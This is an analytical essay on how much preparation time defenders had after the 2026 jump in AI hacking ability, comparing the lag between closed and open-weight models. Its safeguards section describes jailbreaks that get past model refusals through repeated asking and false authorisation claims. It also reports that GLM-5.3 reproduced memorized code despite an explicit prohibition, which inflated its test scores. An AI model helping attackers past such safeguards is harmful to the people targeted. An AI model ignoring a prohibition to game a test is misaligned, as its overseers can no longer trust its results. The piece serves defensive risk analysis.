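The larger difficulty is that organisations have heard the general advice for years and not followed it. In Verizon's study, only 23 percent of suppliers had added all their missing second login steps, a job that usually takes less than a month per account. A specific warning can still help by persuading managers to pay for postponed work or showing them which part to do first.

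Faster installation should come early on that list because it shortens the response to every later warning. A hospital that cut its delay from 87 days to seven would gain 80 days on each flaw, almost twice the 42 days that Anthropic's staff used Mythos before the announcement.

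## How much preparation time was left in the 2026 jump in hacking ability?

AISI has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023, and in April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps so far, from two closed models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 for selected partners only, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with some of the same abilities, at the end of August. A defender who began preparing on April 7 had 16 days if attackers could use GPT-5.5, and about 143 days if they had to wait for GLM-5.3.

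Most published estimates of the lag between closed and open models are between three and seven months. They measure only the time until an open model is released, so they don't account for attackers who might use a closed one.

### How researchers measure the lag

To find the nominal lag L of an open-weight model, researchers look for an earlier closed model that scored equally well on the same tests, and subtract the release dates:

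L = D_open − D_closed

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, so its lag on those tasks was 131 days. AISI used 70 tasks and allowed five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and eight usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

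The lag was longer when models had to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, has about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

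AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a hacking skill or has trouble following a long plan.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open models were three months behind on average. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months. Barry reports a longer lag on a version of the index that covers only computer security, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

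| Published | Tests | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch's general index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| October 2026 | Epoch's security index | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus's lag of 5.7 months, for the earlier open model GLM-5, falls in the same range.

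The studies disagree on whether open models are catching up. AISI's internal tests had put open models from January to September 2025 six to ten months behind, so by its measure the lag has shrunk. The lag has grown slightly on Epoch's general index. Each result depends on a few leading models, and one unusually good release can change it by months.

Converting a score gap into months also involves choices. Epoch's average gap in May was eight points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models 259 days apart, so basing the estimate on that pair would put open models eight and a half months behind, about twice Epoch's figure.

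The scores are also uncertain. In the May data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but Epoch's range was 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out when we compare them. Even so, quoting a lag to the nearest month overstates its precision.

Epoch's October figure also measures something slightly different from AISI's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the security index, between GPT-5.4 with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 162. OpenAI released those two models on March 5 and April 23, roughly six to seven months before Epoch published the comparison. But attackers could download GLM-5.3 from the end of August, 176 days after GPT-5.4's release and 127 days after GPT-5.5's. That lag of about four to six months is close to AISI's result.

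The lag may also be shorter for an attacker than AISI measured. AISI gave the models the same number of tokens rather than the same budget. A long attack on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger model. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

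### What the lag leaves out

All these measurements start when the closed model comes out, so they omit the time when only its developer had it. They also omit the date on which a particular defender learned of the capability. If attackers need open weights, the defender's usable window is

W_i = L − (K_i − D_closed)

With a lag of five months, a hospital that learns of the capability two months after the closed release has three months left to prepare, while a partner that the developer told one month before the release has six.

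Researchers can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. AISI found that open models took four to seven months to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. It warns that this lag does not predict whether open models will match the April jump, but in July defenders had little better evidence. Four to seven months after April 7 is August 7 to November 7, and GLM-5.3 appeared in that period.

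Anthropic's own estimate was less helpful. On June 2, it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about 87 days later. By September 29, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". The June estimate was not necessarily wrong, because it was about many companies and GLM-5.3 came from one. But a bank that took the estimate to guarantee at least six months would have had only about half the time it planned for.

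Attackers with little hardware may have to wait longer. Epoch AI's list of studies, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year. If that still holds, someone with only a home computer might have to wait until spring 2027 for abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Most criminals could avoid the wait by renting a larger machine.

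### The dates for Mythos Preview

The next table gives the number of days from each possible start of the window to each possible end. For example, April 7 to August 28 is 143 days (the remaining 23 days of April, 31 in May, 30 in June, 31 in July and 28 in August).

| Start of the window, 2026 | To GPT-5.5's public release, April 23 | To GLM-5.3's weights, about August 28 | If no open model had caught up by October 23 |
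|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use at Anthropic, February 24 | 58 | 185 | More than 241 |
| Leak of the draft announcement, March 26 | 28 | 155 | More than 211 |
| Official announcement, April 7 | 16 | 143 | More than 199 |
| Google's report of an AI-developed zero-day, May 11 | −18 | 109 | More than 165 |

The last column is for readers who think GLM-5.3 fell short of Mythos Preview. October 23 is the date of Mantell and Stewart's comparison, in which the best open model still scored below Mythos. On that view, preparation time had not yet run out by that date, so the column's numbers are minimums.

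The August date is slightly uncertain. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which gives August 28. Ament and colleagues also date the release to August, so the weights came at most three days late. Without the delay, every number in that column would be 14 lower. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, believes this was the first time a Chinese developer publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

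A defender might prefer to start counting from the first independent evaluation. Anthropic included some outside testers' results in the system card it published with the announcement, so a reader who accepted those would also start from April 7. A more cautious reader might wait for testers to publish their own reports. If that takes d days, 143 − d days remain before GLM-5.3. A wait of 31 days, as with GLM-5.2, would leave 112 days, but GPT-5.5 would have been public for more than two weeks by the end of that wait. Some people wanted even more evidence, and in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho gathered what was publicly known about the model's hacking.

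The invented bank needs five months to install protection. If it had started work on April 7, it would have finished on September 7, ten days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. If it had started when the news leaked on March 26, it would have finished on August 26, two days before the release, but few banks would begin a five-month project because of a news story that named no vulnerable software. If it had waited for Google's report in May, it would have finished on October 11, about six weeks after the release.

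The bank would have been late in every case against attackers who could use GPT-5.5. Even if Anthropic had told the bank about Mythos on the first day of internal use, the bank would have finished preparing on July 24, three months after GPT-5.5 came out.

Some smaller jobs were short enough to finish before GLM-5.3. A software fix that took four months from report to installation would have reached users around August 7 if the maintainer had received the report on April 7. Most maintainers heard about flaws in their software later than that, because someone had to find and check the flaws first.

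### Had an open model caught up by August 28?

GLM-5.3's position depends a good deal on the test. Z.ai published the first three results below, and the last comes from Epoch.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
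| Epoch's security index | 160 | Mythos Preview: 165 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, on CyberGym, but Mythos 5 was far better at building working attacks. An attacker needs both the ability CyberGym tests and the ability to build working attacks, so the CyberGym result alone is weak evidence that preparation time had run out.

But the window in the table concerns Mythos Preview, which was easier to catch up with. CAISI had measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, only slightly above GLM-5.3's score. Different testers measured the two models and may have used different settings, so the small difference means little. The improvement among open models is clearer. CAISI measured 21 percent for GLM-5.2, released in June, and later 32 percent for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July.

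Anthropic's tests gave a similar impression. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate this result. It sells a competing product and argues for safeguards, so evidence that a free rival is dangerous helps its case. But reporting the result also meant admitting that others could now download much of the capability it had reserved for its partners.

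GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, which includes more than one kind of test. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests. GPT-5.5 was three points below Mythos Preview, yet AISI names the two together as the April jump. If GPT-5.5 is accepted as comparable to Mythos Preview, this index alone gives little reason to reject GLM-5.3, which was only two points below GPT-5.5.

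A threshold of 165 points rules out both. Even then, defenders' time to prepare for attackers who can use closed models ended no later than around September 3, 149 days after the Mythos announcement, when OpenAI released Astra, which scored 171.

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could complete entire attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the model had to choose a way into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when an approach failed. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

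Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it lagged by about eight and a half months, longer than any other lag measured in 2026. But Irregular was comparing the general course of progress, so GLM-5.3 may have been closer to a later model.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores for finding flaws. It tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code with deliberately inserted flaws. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, code the model had memorized in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can find an inserted flaw by looking for what has changed. This helps much less with a real zero-day, because the memorized code usually contains the flaw too.

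GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory may have raised scores there too. But Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the effect on a comparison between open and closed models could be small.

Results outside benchmarks suggest that GLM-5.3 had some of the abilities that worried people about Mythos. Ament and colleagues used it to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users could install the fixes. Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Axios reports that the company credits its GLM models with finding them and rates more than 1,000 as high or critical severity. Maintainers have rejected many flaws reported by AI models, so the number of real flaws may be lower.

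August 28 is therefore a reasonable end date for a defender worried about criminals using published fixes to work out attacks. The date is less certain for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, the ability that first made Mythos famous. A hospital that installs updates slowly has more reason to fear the first, simpler kind of attack, so it can reasonably count at most 143 days of preparation time from the announcement.

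### How far safeguards delay attackers

April 23 ends the window only for attackers who could get GPT-5.5 to help them despite its safeguards.

Fasano and colleagues compared the safeguards of open and closed models in simulated tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. At a 64 percent success rate, an attacker needs fewer than two attempts on average. If a closed model blocked 99 of every 100 attempts, the attacker would need about 100, and the developer could notice and ban the account long before then.

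Anthropic tested only simple techniques, and only on its own models. A test with no successes also doesn't show that success is impossible, since a technique that works about 3 percent of the time could still fail 100 times in a row. The hacker Uren described had already got past the safeguards of two closed models, largely by claiming to have authorisation. GPT-5.5 may have had better safeguards, but the September tests of Claude don't show how well OpenAI's model resisted such claims in April.

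The most likely effect of safeguards is that fewer attackers get through at first. Suppose ten criminal groups want to attack the bank, and GPT-5.5's safeguards stop eight of them. The bank starts work on April 7 and finishes on September 7. Two groups can attack it for the 127 days from April 23 to August 28, and all ten can for the next ten days. If we multiply groups by days, the exposure is

2 × 127 + 10 × 10 = 354

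Without safeguards, all ten groups could have attacked for 137 days, an exposure of 1,370 group-days. The safeguards cut the bank's exposure by about three quarters, even though the first attackers still arrived 16 days after the announcement. This reduction would help less at a hospital that a single intrusion could shut down, since two groups are enough to cause one.

Safeguards on open models add little delay. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

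Open releases also help defenders. A security team outside Anthropic's programme could download GLM-5.3 in August and use it to search its own systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt. This objection is stronger for hospitals than for software companies, which can repair their own code quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also expected such open models to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though OpenAI competes with Z.ai.

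### What the May exploit can tell us

Eighteen days after GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, Google reported the zero-day attack that criminals had developed with AI. Google did not name the model or say when the criminals did the work. They may have used GPT-5.5 or another model of Mythos's class, or they may have started before April 23 with an older model.

The attack also required a valid password for each target and was much less impressive than what Mythos Preview could do. Google's Big Sleep had found a zero-day with an earlier model, so this attack may have required little more than the AI available in 2025.

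The −18 in the table is therefore only the time between a product release and a news report. If an older model was good enough, criminals could have developed this kind of attack before Anthropic's staff first used Mythos, and April 23 and August 28 are both too late as end dates for preparing against it. The 109 days from the report to GLM-5.3 are still useful to a defender who took the report as a warning of stronger attacks.

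Later events are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws made public that month, including one in the software platform GitLab, as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. It came about two months after GLM-5.3's weights were released, but the timing does not show that attackers were using GLM-5.3. Defenders were also using AI to search for flaws, and many may have become public because defenders found them first. Lambert also mentions reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, which he takes as a sign that the system is working.
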